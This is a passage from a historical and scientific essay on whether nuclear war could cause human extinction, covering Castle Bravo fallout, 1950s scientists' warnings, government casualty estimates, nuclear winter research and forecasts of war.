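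Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had left the wartime bomb project in 1944 and now worked at a London hospital. At a meeting in Belgium he met Yasushi Nishiwaki, a Japanese biophysicist who had examined the Lucky Dragon and gave him data on the ash. Japanese chemists had found uranium-237 in it, and this told Rotblat how the bomb worked:

1. Uranium-237 has a half-life of about a week and is not found in natural ore, so the bomb must have made it.
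2. It forms when a very fast neutron hits ordinary uranium (uranium-238) and knocks two neutrons out. Few neutrons from fission are fast enough, but the fusion of deuterium with tritium produces plenty that are.
3. Neutrons this fast also split uranium-238, at a roughly similar rate.
4. A large amount of uranium-237 therefore meant that the fusion neutrons had split a large amount of ordinary uranium.

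Rotblat concluded that Bravo was a three-stage bomb and that most of its energy came from fission. He published this in the spring of 1955, after the Commission had released its figures. According to later accounts, fission produced about 10 of the 15 Mt.

The doses the Commission reported, which ran from 150 to 5,000 roentgens, support him. A megaton of fission leaves about 300,000 megacuries of radioactivity an hour after the explosion, according to *Radiations from Fallout and Their Effects* (Dunning, 1957). If only the trigger had produced fission products, with a generous yield of 0.1 Mt, and all its debris had fallen evenly on the 7,000 square miles, standard conversion factors give a dose outdoors of about 50 roentgens in 36 hours. That is not enough to kill, and it is below even the lowest dose reported. The debris from 10 Mt of fission would have given about 5,000 roentgens, so a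 fraction of it could account for the reported doses.

Ordinary uranium is cheap and has no critical mass, so a designer could keep adding it to make a bigger explosion, and the fallout would grow with the yield.

### The warnings of 1954 and 1955

On 12 March 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war with modern weapons would mean the end of world civilisation, though he did not say that everybody would die. The Lucky Dragon had not yet reached port, so he was not reacting to news of its crew.

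Later that month Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, and several colleagues went much further in a memorandum for the party leaders, drafted as an article for publication. The historian David Holloway describes the memorandum in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Kurchatov and his colleagues wrote that within a few years the world's stock of nuclear explosives would be large enough to make life impossible across the globe, and that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would have the same effect. They concluded that humanity faced an enormous threat of an end to all life on Earth.

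Their number was far too low, even though they were the people best placed to know. A hundred bombs the size of Bravo would yield 1,500 Mt. Even if all of it came from fission, it would take at least 160 times that yield for global fallout to give people everywhere an average dose of 4 gray. The leadership did not publish the article. Nikita Khrushchev and others attacked Malenkov's statement as a political error, and in April he retreated to the orthodox view that a war would destroy capitalism.

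Russell brought the fear to a mass audience in "Man's Peril", a BBC radio talk on 23 December 1954. In the central passage, quoted in Torres's *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (2023), he said the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race". The authorities he named did not support so strong a claim. Lord Adrian, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, had spoken only of a possibility that repeated explosions would produce more radioactivity than anyone could tolerate or escape. The experts were not unanimous either. In 1953 Bethe had thought it would take around 100,000 Mt of fission to bring the world's population even to a safe limit for strontium-90, but his memorandum was secret.

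Russell then turned the talk into the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which he released in London on 9 July 1955. Ten of its eleven signatories, who included Rotblat, Muller and Bridgman, had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. The sentence about the authorities now said that such a war "might possibly" end the human race. Russell had said on the radio that a bomb could be 25,000 times as powerful as Hiroshima's, which would be 375 Mt, and the manifesto reduced this to 2,500 times. The signatories added that no expert considered the worst results certain, only possible, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". But they kept the line that if many hydrogen bombs were used, "it is feared" there would be universal death.

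Six days later, eighteen Nobel laureates issued the Mainau Declaration at a meeting on Lake Constance. Otto Hahn, who had helped discover fission, led the effort, and Compton was among the signers. They wrote that science was giving mankind the means to destroy itself. More narrowly, they claimed that a full-scale war could contaminate the Earth so badly that whole peoples, including neutral ones, would perish.

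| Warning | What would happen | How likely, if war came |
|---|---|---|
| Malenkov, March 1954 | End of world civilisation | Certain |
| Kurchatov and colleagues, March 1954 | End of all life on Earth | Follows from about 100 hydrogen bombs |
| Russell, December 1954 | End of the human race | "Quite likely" |
| Russell–Einstein Manifesto, July 1955 | End of the human race | "Might possibly" |
| Mainau Declaration, July 1955 | Destruction of whole peoples | Possible |

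The manifesto is the most famous of these warnings and one of the more carefully worded. Russell had used stronger wording, "may well", in his letter to Einstein in February 1955.

Before Castle Bravo, Einstein had warned on television in 1950 of the end of all life, and Szilard had described on the radio how to kill everyone. Torres therefore overstates the change in arguing that people began to take human extinction seriously only in 1954 and that almost nobody had mentioned it before. After Bravo, Russell could point to a bomb that had made fishermen ill, instead of relying on one that nobody had built, as Szilard had done.

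### What governments expected of a real war

In 1954, American military analysts secretly estimated the fallout from an attack on the United States in which 15-megaton bombs hit 106 cities and five air bases, one bomb for each target. They concluded that there would be nowhere in the country to hide.

In Britain, a committee under the civil servant William Strath reported to ministers in March 1955. It assumed that ten hydrogen bombs of 10 Mt each would be dropped at night on the main cities, without evacuation or proper shelter. About 12 million of the country's 51 million people would die, and 4 million more would be seriously injured. Blast and heat would kill about 9 million, and radiation would kill most of the rest.

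If Bravo is a fair guide, 100 Mt of ground bursts would contaminate about 47,000 square miles, or half the area of the United Kingdom. The Strath Report's estimate of radiation deaths was lower than this area suggests, partly because some fallout would blow out to sea and partly because brick houses give fair protection. Survivors in the affected areas would still have had to stay indoors for a week or more while food, water and medical care broke down. The committee recommended evacuation and a shelter programme, but the government decided it could not afford the shelters. The report stayed secret until 2002.

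In June 1959 a US congressional subcommittee chaired by Chet Holifield held five days of public hearings on a hypothetical attack by 263 bombs, with a total yield of 1,446 Mt, on 224 American targets. All the bombs exploded at ground level, which makes early fallout as bad as possible. The witnesses assumed that another 2,500 Mt exploded elsewhere in the northern hemisphere.

Using the 1950 census population of 151 million, they estimated that 23 million Americans would die on the first day and 26 million later from their injuries. Another 20 million would be hurt but survive. Fallout would cause about a quarter of the deaths. The subcommittee concluded that a national system of shelters could reduce the death toll from about 30 per cent of the population to about 3 per cent. This estimate was optimistic because it assumed that people would reach shelter in time and find enough food and water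 there, and it did not count deaths from hunger or disease after they came out.

The hypothetical 1959 attack was almost as heavy as the one military analysts had imagined in 1954, yet two-thirds of the population would have survived it. The two results are compatible because dangerous fallout might reach every region without killing everyone there. The 1954 analysts also predicted larger contaminated areas than other agencies did. If each megaton endangered as much area as it did at Bravo, 1,446 Mt would put about 675,000 square miles at risk, a little over a fifth of the American mainland.

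The British and American estimates were for countries at the centre of the war, and neither predicted that everyone in the target country would die, let alone everyone in the world.

### Covering the Earth

A rough sum, like the earlier one for blast, shows how far the arsenals were from covering the world's 57 million square miles of land with lethal fallout. The number of bombs needed is

57 million ÷ area one bomb makes deadly.

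The figure of 7,000 square miles is a high estimate of the lethal area, because Bravo's fallout would have killed only a small share of people outdoors at the outer edge. The inner belt, where nearly everyone outdoors would have been at risk, covered about 2,200 square miles, assuming it tapered at both ends.

| Area per 15 Mt bomb | Bombs needed | Total yield | Compared with US arsenal of 1960 |
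|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 square miles | about 8,100 | about 122,000 Mt | 6 times |
| 2,200 square miles | about 26,000 | about 390,000 Mt | 19 times |

Soviet weapons would not have made up the shortfall. Even if each of the roughly 1,600 Soviet warheads of 1960 had yielded 3 Mt, which is probably too high, they would have added less than 5,000 Mt.

The first row may overstate the megatonnage required. Half of the land is uninhabited, and leaving it out would reduce the requirement to about 61,000 Mt. People who could not leave contaminated ground would also keep receiving radiation after the first 36 hours, which might double the deadly area. With both adjustments, the requirement is about 30,000 Mt, which is 1.5 times the American arsenal and not far above the two arsenals combined.

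But that figure holds only if the attacker spreads the bombs evenly over every inhabited part of the world (including countries not involved in the war), everyone stays outdoors, and the wind lays the plumes side by side with no gaps. In practice, many bombs would fall close together around the same cities and bases, so their plumes would overlap. Other plumes would drift over the sea, and some bombs would fail or never leave the ground.

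Many bombs would also explode in the air, because an air burst spreads blast damage over a wider area of a city. When the fireball does not touch the ground, nearly all the debris becomes global fallout. Strauss said such explosions produced no serious fallout hazard, which was fair for early fallout but left out global fallout.

The more of a bomb's fission products fall within a day, the less remains to travel round the world, and what does travel that far has largely decayed by the time it lands. Libby, who had led Project SUNSHINE and became a commissioner in 1954, wanted to use this trade-off to protect distant populations. Kunkle and Ristvet recount that he had sand loaded onto the test barges in 1956 so that more of the radioactivity would fall near the explosion. There was too little sand to make a noticeable difference.

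Shelter further weakens the case for extinction. A basement reduces the dose to a tenth, which by the figures in the earlier table would have saved most people beyond about a hundred miles. They would have had to stay there for at least the first few days, when the radiation was most intense, and for several weeks in the worst places. Many people had no basement or stored water, so a large war could still have killed hundreds of millions, but extinction would have required that nobody anywhere had adequate shelter.

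The calculation gives a very different answer for a single large country. Covering the Soviet Union's area of about 8.6 million square miles with fallout would take around 1,200 Bravo-sized bombs, with a total yield of about 18,500 Mt. In 1960, ten years after *Time* had played down the danger to whole continents, the American arsenal had a slightly larger total yield than that, enough to cover the Soviet Union, at least on paper.

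### *On the Beach* and the southern hemisphere

In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), nuclear war has already killed everyone in the northern hemisphere. People in Melbourne wait for the radioactivity to drift south, and the government hands out pills so they can avoid a slow death. By the end, the last of them are dying. The 1959 film brought the story to a larger audience in the same year as the congressional hearings.

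Early fallout could not have killed people across the southern hemisphere, because it travels a few hundred miles in a day and nearly all the likely targets were far north of the equator. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, characters explain that the boundary between the northern and southern winds moves with the seasons and lets contaminated air through. Air does cross the equator, but the lower atmospheres of the two hemispheres take about a year to mix, and rain removes most dust from the lower air within weeks. Debris in the stratosphere can cross before it comes down. Roughly a quarter of the strontium-90 from the atmospheric tests fell in the southern hemisphere, although most of the tests took place in the north.

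Shute's war involves about 4,700 bombs, many of them containing cobalt, whose fallout would still be dangerous when it reached the Southern Hemisphere. If the bombs averaged 2 Mt, their total yield would be close to the 10,000 Mt in Szilard's calculation. If they also produced as much cobalt-60 as Szilard assumed, and a quarter of it fell in the Southern Hemisphere, the ground there would hold half the world average per square kilometre. Someone outdoors would then receive about 8 gray in the first year, which could kill many people without good shelter.

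It is not credible that fallout from the weapons governments owned would have killed everyone. Even 10,000 Mt of fission would have given people around the world an average dose of about 0.08 sieverts from global fallout, with less in the Southern Hemisphere than in the Northern. The Southern Hemisphere had perhaps a tenth of the world's population, or some 300 million people, most of them far from any target. Fallout would have raised their risk of cancer, but famine would have been the more serious danger in the first years.

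## Smoke, cold and ozone loss: what the 1950s scientists did not calculate

A war between the great powers would have left most of the southern hemisphere with little fallout, but it might still have ruined harvests there. Around 1970 atmospheric chemists began to realize that nuclear explosions could destroy much of the ozone layer. In the early 1980s they added that smoke from burning cities could reduce sunlight around the world for months or years. None of the scientists who warned of extinction in the 1950s had calculated either effect.

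### Dust and volcanoes

The idea that a nuclear war might cool the Earth is almost as old as the bomb. In March 1947 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Poul Anderson and F. N. Waldrop in which dust from a recent war blocks the sunlight and may be starting an ice age. Shortly before the Mike test in 1952, Major Norair Lulejian of the US Air Force and the astronomer Natarajan Visvanathan studied whether the explosion would change the climate. They found no appreciable chance that it would, and few people were allowed to see their report.

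Scientists could compare the bomb with volcanic eruptions such as Krakatoa's in 1883, which had noticeably reduced the sunlight reaching the ground. Samuel Glasstone, who edited the American government's 1957 handbook on nuclear weapons, wrote that even the largest bomb probably left no more than about 1 per cent as much debris in the air as Krakatoa had, and that no test had detectably reduced sunlight.

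This was reassuring about one bomb, but a war would involve many. By Glasstone's figure, a hundred of the largest bombs exploded on the ground would match Krakatoa. The American arsenal of 1960 had a total yield equal to almost 1,400 bombs the size of Bravo, or about 14 Krakatoas. The US Weather Bureau had conceded in 1956 that a large enough war, with megaton bombs bursting on the ground, might conceivably cause an ice age.

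The comparison was also poor because eruptions cool the Earth mainly through droplets of sulphuric acid, whereas a bomb's cooling effect depends on how much dust it lifts that is fine enough to stay in the stratosphere. In 1985 an American scientific committee estimated that a ground burst lifts about 300,000 tonnes of dust per megaton into the stratosphere, 8 per cent of it in particles around a thousandth of a millimetre across. By that estimate, the 1,446 Mt attack that Congress considered in 1959 would have lifted 35 million tonnes of fine dust. A later study found that 10 million tonnes, if kept in the stratosphere permanently, would cool the Earth by about 2 °C. Dust from a war would settle within a year or two and so have less effect, but it might have damaged a harvest.

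### Could anyone have foreseen the smoke?

Scientists in the 1950s had evidence that bombing could start firestorms and that smoke could darken the sky far from a fire. Allied bombing started a firestorm in Hamburg in 1943, and the atomic bomb started another at Hiroshima, where black rain fell afterwards. In September 1950 smoke from forest fires in western Canada darkened the sky over the eastern United States, and Harry Wexler, who led research at the Weather Bureau, described it in an article, "The Great Smoke Pall". In April 1957 *Astounding* printed "Torch", a story by Christopher Anvil in which a warhead ignites an oil field and the soot brings Arctic cold to much of North America and the Soviet Union.

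Experience gave scientists little reason to worry that smoke would cool the climate. American bombers burned more than 60 Japanese cities in 1945, and nobody noticed the world getting colder. Modern proponents of the nuclear winter theory think the war's five greatest city fires put too little smoke into the stratosphere for the instruments of the time to detect, about a twentieth of what a hundred such fires would put there today. In the 1950s, nobody had a computer model that could calculate how much a given amount of smoke would change the temperature. In a 1966 RAND memorandum, E. S. Batten noted that large fires might alter local weather, but thought scientists did not understand the atmosphere well enough to say how. *Nuclear War Nuclear Winter and the Food System*, an overview written for a United Nations panel, dates scientific recognition of the climatic effects to the early 1980s.

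A physicist in 1955 could have estimated how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how much sunlight it would block, but would have had to guess how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere and how cold the ground would get.

### Nitrogen oxides and the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. The ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, which burns skin, injures eyes and harms plants. A nuclear fireball heats the air so much that some of its nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitric oxide, and the cloud then cools too fast for all of it to break up again. Nitric oxide destroys ozone in two steps:

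1. Nitric oxide takes an atom from ozone, leaving nitrogen dioxide and ordinary oxygen.
2. Nitrogen dioxide meets a free oxygen atom, leaving nitric oxide and ordinary oxygen.

The second step releases the nitric oxide again, so one molecule can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Observers of the early tests could see the reddish-brown colour that nitrogen oxides gave the clouds, but nobody in the 1950s knew enough chemistry to calculate the effect on ozone. The chemist Paul Crutzen worked out the importance of nitrogen oxides for ozone around 1970, and John Hampson applied the idea to nuclear war in 1974.

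In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences studied the effects of a 10,000 Mt war. Each megaton makes about 5,000 tonnes of nitric oxide, so such a war would make 50 million tonnes. All other sources add only about 1.2 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere each year. The Academy's scientists concluded that the war might destroy 30 to 70 per cent of the ozone over the northern hemisphere and 20 to 40 per cent over the southern, and that the layer would take several years to recover. They expected any cooling to be slight but could not rule out something more dramatic. The Academy's president, Philip Handler, judged that the human species would survive.

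The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 should have put about 1.5 million tonnes of nitric oxide into the stratosphere, more than a normal year's supply. Ozone was down 2.2 per cent in 1963, but the decline had begun before the tests, and researchers who compared the records in 1973 found no link between the two. This is good evidence that a few hundred megatons do little harm to the ozone layer, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a war thirty times as large.

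By 1982 the danger had also shrunk because the superpowers had been replacing their biggest bombs with larger numbers of smaller, more accurate warheads. Only explosions of roughly a megaton or more produce clouds that carry much nitric oxide high into the stratosphere. When Crutzen and the chemist John Birks redid the calculation for the newer arsenals, they found that the ozone loss would not be very significant.

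### From "twilight at noon" to nuclear winter

Crutzen and Birks then considered fires, almost as an afterthought, in their 1982 paper. They assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest and produce 200 to 400 million tonnes of smoke particles. The smoke would cut the midday sunlight reaching the ground to between a half and less than a hundredth of normal. They did not calculate how much colder it would get.

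Later researchers concentrated on cities, which contain more fuel per square metre and produce blacker smoke. Their theory works like this:

1. The flash and the blast start many fires, which merge into a firestorm. Its rising column of hot air carries soot to a height of 10 to 15 kilometres.
2. Sunlight warms the black soot and the air around it, which rises further, into the stratosphere.
3. There is no rain at that height to wash the soot out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years.
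4. The soot absorbs sunlight high above the ground, while heat from the ground still escapes to space. The surface cools and rainfall declines.

The dimming follows a simple formula. If each square metre of the Earth has *m* grams of soot above it, the fraction of overhead sunlight that gets through is roughly

e^(−7m),

where 7 is about the number of square metres of light that a gram of fine soot can block.

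| Soot in the stratosphere | Grams above each square metre | Sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 0.01 | 93% |
| 47 million tonnes | 0.09 | 52% |
| 150 million tonnes | 0.29 | 13% |

The real figures differ because soot spreads unevenly and gradually falls out of the air, but full climate models give similar results. Thirty times as much soot blocks only about thirteen times as much light, because each addition of soot has less light left to block.

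In December 1983 Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known from their initials as TTAPS, published the first estimates of the cooling. They calculated that wars of several thousand megatons could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25 °C. They thought even 100 megatons, if it all fell on cities, might bring months of frost in summer. In a companion paper, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 colleagues concluded that nobody could rule out human extinction. Their claim was cautious, but it was based on a physical mechanism, which most of the warnings of the 1950s lacked.

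The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat. When Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider included both, they found much milder cooling, and in 1986 they wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly low probability. The theory lost further credibility in 1991, after Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Some of the TTAPS scientists predicted climate effects well beyond the Gulf, but the smoke stayed too low to cause them and did not last.

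In 2007 the same scientists and their colleagues used models that followed the soot up through the stratosphere. The predicted cold was less extreme than in the first TTAPS results, but lasted about a decade. They also found a new threat to ozone, because hot soot warms the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. This loss does not require large bombs. In 2008 Michael Mills and colleagues calculated that a hundred bombs of Hiroshima's size, used on cities in India and Pakistan, could remove up to 70 per cent of the ozone over high northern latitudes.

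### How many would starve

In 2022, a team led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University published the most detailed estimates of the famine. They put six quantities of soot into a climate model, used the results to run models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how many people each country could feed at the end of the second year.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
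|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Every row but the last describes a war between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Its total yield is 440 Mt, about a fiftieth of the 1960 American arsenal, yet it leaves four-fifths of the world's people without food. (Xia's team used the 2010 population, about 6.7 billion.) Farmland cools by almost 15 °C on average, and after three or four years the main crops supply about 90 per cent fewer calories.

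These numbers depend heavily on what people do. Xia's team assumed that international trade in food stops, that people have eaten all the stored food by the end of the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to humans. If countries shared all their food equally, wasted none and gave people all the crops now used as feed, everyone would have enough to eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot, though not with 150 million. The 2.5 billion deaths in the 47-million-tonne case would therefore result from failures of distribution as well as from the cold.

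The team left out some things that would make matters worse, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser and damage to crops from ultraviolet light, and they stopped counting after two years, before the worst harvests. But they also left out things that would ease the food shortage. They assumed that farmers would not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, ignored foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, and did not reduce the demand for food as people died.

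### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

Xia's team assumed an amount of soot instead of calculating how the cities would burn. Their critics disagree with them most about this assumption.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the smallest war in the table, with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, but also modelled the fires. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual estimate of 5 million. Nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where rain would soon remove it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got much the same cooling as the Rutgers group. The two groups agree fairly well about what soot in the stratosphere would do to the climate, but disagree about how much would get there.

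Alan Robock of Rutgers and two colleagues replied that Reisner's team had based its fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, which contains far less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city. They also objected that the simulated fire ran for only about 40 minutes. At Hiroshima, the separate fires took almost three hours to merge into a firestorm. The Los Alamos group then tried denser fuel and still got no firestorm, because the fires ran short of oxygen. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *a non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the group's position is that firestorms are highly unlikely even with very high fuel loads. Hiroshima shows that they are possible, at least in a city built largely of wood. In 2020 a group at the Livermore laboratory found that smoke from sparse fuel stayed low and soon washed out, while smoke from very dense fuel rose high enough to cool the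 Earth.

Recent wildfires support one part of the Rutgers theory. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 warmed in the sun, rose through the stratosphere and lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot. The smallest war in the table involves at least 250 times as much, and the largest at least 7,500 times as much.

Both groups have a stake in the answer. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and the TTAPS scientists announced their results to promote arms control. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, presents the field as divided, and an official American review has not settled the dispute.

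In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee set up at Congress's request traced how nuclear explosions could lead to famine and listed what scientists did not know about each step. It ran no models of its own, gave no death toll and left out fallout. The committee considered knowledge of the climate system relatively robust, but was much less sure what would burn in a modern city, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. It warned that old city fires may be a poor guide because building materials have changed.

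The committee also thought that earlier studies had assumed wars much larger than were now plausible. Its own largest scenario assumes that each side uses half its stockpile, for a total of 2,000 warheads. If each warhead produced as much soot as in Xia's worst case, the total would be about 70 million tonnes, or less if many of them hit missile silos and airfields in open country. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee's main message at the launch was that researchers should study the range of possible outcomes instead of extreme cases.

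The UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a panel of scientists on the effects of nuclear war, which will report in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. As of early October 2026 the panel had not published its conclusions. Its deputy chair, an atomic bomb survivor named Tomonaga, told reporters he hoped to use science to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", as Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* reported. None of the modelling described here supports that claim. The Pugwash scientists also still hold meetings on the subject. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described cooling greater than in the last ice age for some of the larger quantities of soot, and worried about the collapse of global supply chains.

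### Who would be left?

If the Rutgers group is right, a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere would cut the food supply of Russia, China, France and the United States by about 99 per cent each by the end of the second year, and nearly everyone there who survived the bombs would starve. India would lose about 65 per cent of its food supply and Pakistan about 84 per cent. In Australia wheat would grow almost as well as before, or even better, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most places. Worldwide, about a billion people would still have enough to eat.

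For humanity to die out, people far from any likely battlefield would all have to die too. Australia and New Zealand alone have over 30 million people, and if 99.9 per cent of them died, over 30,000 would be left. The two countries might face large numbers of refugees, years without imported fuel or medicine, and strong ultraviolet light as the smoke cleared. Each of these could kill many people, but it is hard to see how they would kill everyone in two countries that could still grow food.

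Several people have tried to judge how likely human extinction would be if a nuclear war happened. The physicist Brian Martin argued in 1982 that the idea that nuclear war would cause extinction had little or no scientific basis. He estimated that a major war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, that famine and disease might kill several hundred million more, and that most people in Africa, South America and southern Asia would be physically unharmed. He thought ozone loss was unlikely to be a serious danger. But he was writing just as Crutzen and Birks published their paper, and he did not allow for smoke. If Xia's worst case is right, Martin's estimate of deaths was several times too low, though his conclusion about extinction still holds.

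In a 2012 interview, Luke Oman, a climate scientist who had worked on the 2007 models, put the chance that 150 million tonnes of soot would leave no human alive at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His main comparison was with the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, some 70,000 years ago. That eruption may have cooled the Earth by a similar amount, and a much smaller human population survived it. Oman understands the climate side of the problem, but his estimate is a judgement. Nobody can derive it from the models, because they do not include how the last survivors would behave.

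In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. His figure is not directly comparable with Oman's estimate, which is at least ten times lower. Ord included the chance that the war never happens, which lowers his figure, and counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, which raises it. If we take a made-up figure of 10 per cent for the chance of a full-scale war over the century, Ord's figure would imply a 1 per cent risk of extinction or permanent collapse given such a war, which is 100 to 1,000 times Oman's estimate. Ord also named New Zealand and south-eastern Australia as places likely to survive, perhaps with most of their technology intact.

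In 2025 three researchers at RAND studied whether an artificial intelligence could exterminate humanity, including by using every nuclear weapon in the world. The lead researcher, Michael Vermeer, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that detonating all 12,000 or more warheads would most likely not cause extinction, even if the attacker chose targets to produce as much smoke as possible. He argued that people are too numerous and too scattered, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. He added that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

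Vermeer also pointed out that the fires could not produce as much ash as the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the 150 million tonnes of soot in Xia's worst case would already block most of the sunlight. One estimate of the soot from the impact is a hundred times that, about 15,000 million tonnes, which would make the darkness deeper and longer but not a hundred times as deadly.

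| Estimate | What it assumes | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Martin, 1982 | A major war, without smoke | Little or no scientific basis |
| Oman, 2012 | A war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Nothing: covers the next century, with or without a war | 1 in 1,000, including permanent collapse |
| Scientific American, 2025 | Every warhead in the world explodes | Unlikely, no number given |

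### A war in 1950 or 1960

Smoke depends more on the number of cities that burn than on megatons, so even the small arsenal of 1950 might have mattered. The United States had about 300 bombs, with an average yield of about 33 kilotons. In Xia's table, 250 weapons of 15 to 50 kilotons produce 16 to 27 million tonnes of soot and leave around a billion people without food. But those figures are for the crowded cities of modern South Asia. Soviet cities in 1950 were smaller and had less to burn, and many American bombers would not have reached their targets. The burning of Japan's cities in 1945 also suggests that a war in 1950 would have had a much smaller effect than the table shows.

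By 1960 the United States had about 18,600 warheads, more than the world has today. Its first unified war plan, completed that year, would have used more than 3,000 of them in a full attack. That is fewer than in Xia's worst case, but many were at least ten times as powerful as the weapons in that case and could set fire to an entire metropolitan area. The amount of soot would have depended mostly on how much there was to burn, since a second bomb cannot burn the same city again. The world's cities had about a third as many people as in 2010, so 150 million tonnes is probably a high estimate for a war in 1960, though burning forests could have added to the smoke.

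In other ways a war in 1960 would have been worse than one today. Its megaton bombs would have carried nitric oxide high into the stratosphere. Half the American arsenal had about the same total yield that the Academy assumed in 1975, when it predicted that up to 70 per cent of northern ozone would be lost. Many bombs would have exploded on the ground and lifted dust. As the sky cleared, survivors of the cold would have faced strong ultraviolet light, as well as a dose of fallout that was dangerous mainly because it could cause cancer. If four-fifths of the three billion people then alive had starved, about 600 million would have remained.

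### Were the scientists right for the wrong reason?

Nuclear winter supports some of the 1950s scientists' warnings more than others, although the scientists attributed the danger to a different cause.

The Mainau Declaration claimed that a war could destroy whole peoples, including neutral ones. Fallout from the arsenals of the time could not have done this to countries far from the fighting, but famine might have. Russell went further on the radio, saying that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely" to end the human race. Neither fallout nor smoke makes extinction likely, and on Oman's estimate even the worst soot case would have only a one in thousands chance of killing everyone. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto's statement that such a war "might possibly" end the human race is easier to defend, but only because it claims so little.

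The later discovery about smoke does not make the scientists' reasoning any better. Kurchatov and his colleagues feared the radioactivity from about a hundred hydrogen bombs, and their calculation did not include smoke. That many bombs on large cities might have produced enough smoke to cause a famine, but this would not have ended all life.

Bridgman had made a better argument in 1946, when he warned Bethe about effects that nobody could foresee. His argument was sound for a large war, since within forty years scientists found two serious worldwide effects that nobody had included in the estimates of the 1950s. Anyone estimating in 1955 the risk that such a war would cause extinction should therefore have allowed for undiscovered effects. They could not have known how much to allow, and the argument gave no grounds for calling extinction likely.

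## How likely was a nuclear war?

The risk of extinction depended on how likely a war was and what it would do. Several scientists and their allies thought a war was close, and some gave a date. A dated prediction is much easier to check later than a warning that war will come "unless" governments change course, because if no war comes, whoever gave the warning can always reply that governments did change course.

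### Forecasts with a date

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and worked for twenty years as a government official, made the boldest forecast. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, in December 1960, he told American scientists that the choice was an "either-or". The nuclear powers could accept some risk and limit their weapons, starting with a ban on tests. Otherwise the arms race would speed up and other countries would join it. China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and Snow called it a certainty that within ten years "some of those bombs are going off".

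The outcome was a mixture of the two. The powers agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, but the American stockpile grew by about 40 per cent between 1960 and 1970, to 26,000 warheads, the Soviet stockpile grew faster still, and China tested a bomb in 1964. No state used a nuclear weapon, and none went off by accident. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled a blunter version of the forecast, that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically reduced their arsenals. They did not reduce them, so that version failed. Schelling added that nobody had seemed to find it extravagant, although the strategist Albert Wohlstetter soon used it against the scientists.

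Snow argued on statistical grounds that if enough states make enough weapons, some will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". In the very long run that is true of any risk that does not shrink towards zero, but it does not show when an explosion will happen. The world's stockpiles in the 1960s add up to some 330,000 warhead-years (one warhead existing for one year). A 99 per cent chance of at least one such explosion in that time would require an average of about one for every 70,000 warhead-years, and Snow had no evidence for such a rate. At that rate, there should have been about 30 explosions in the more than two million warhead-years that have now passed, but there have been none. There were plenty of accidents, including the crashes of American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, when conventional explosives in the bombs scattered plutonium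 over the ground.

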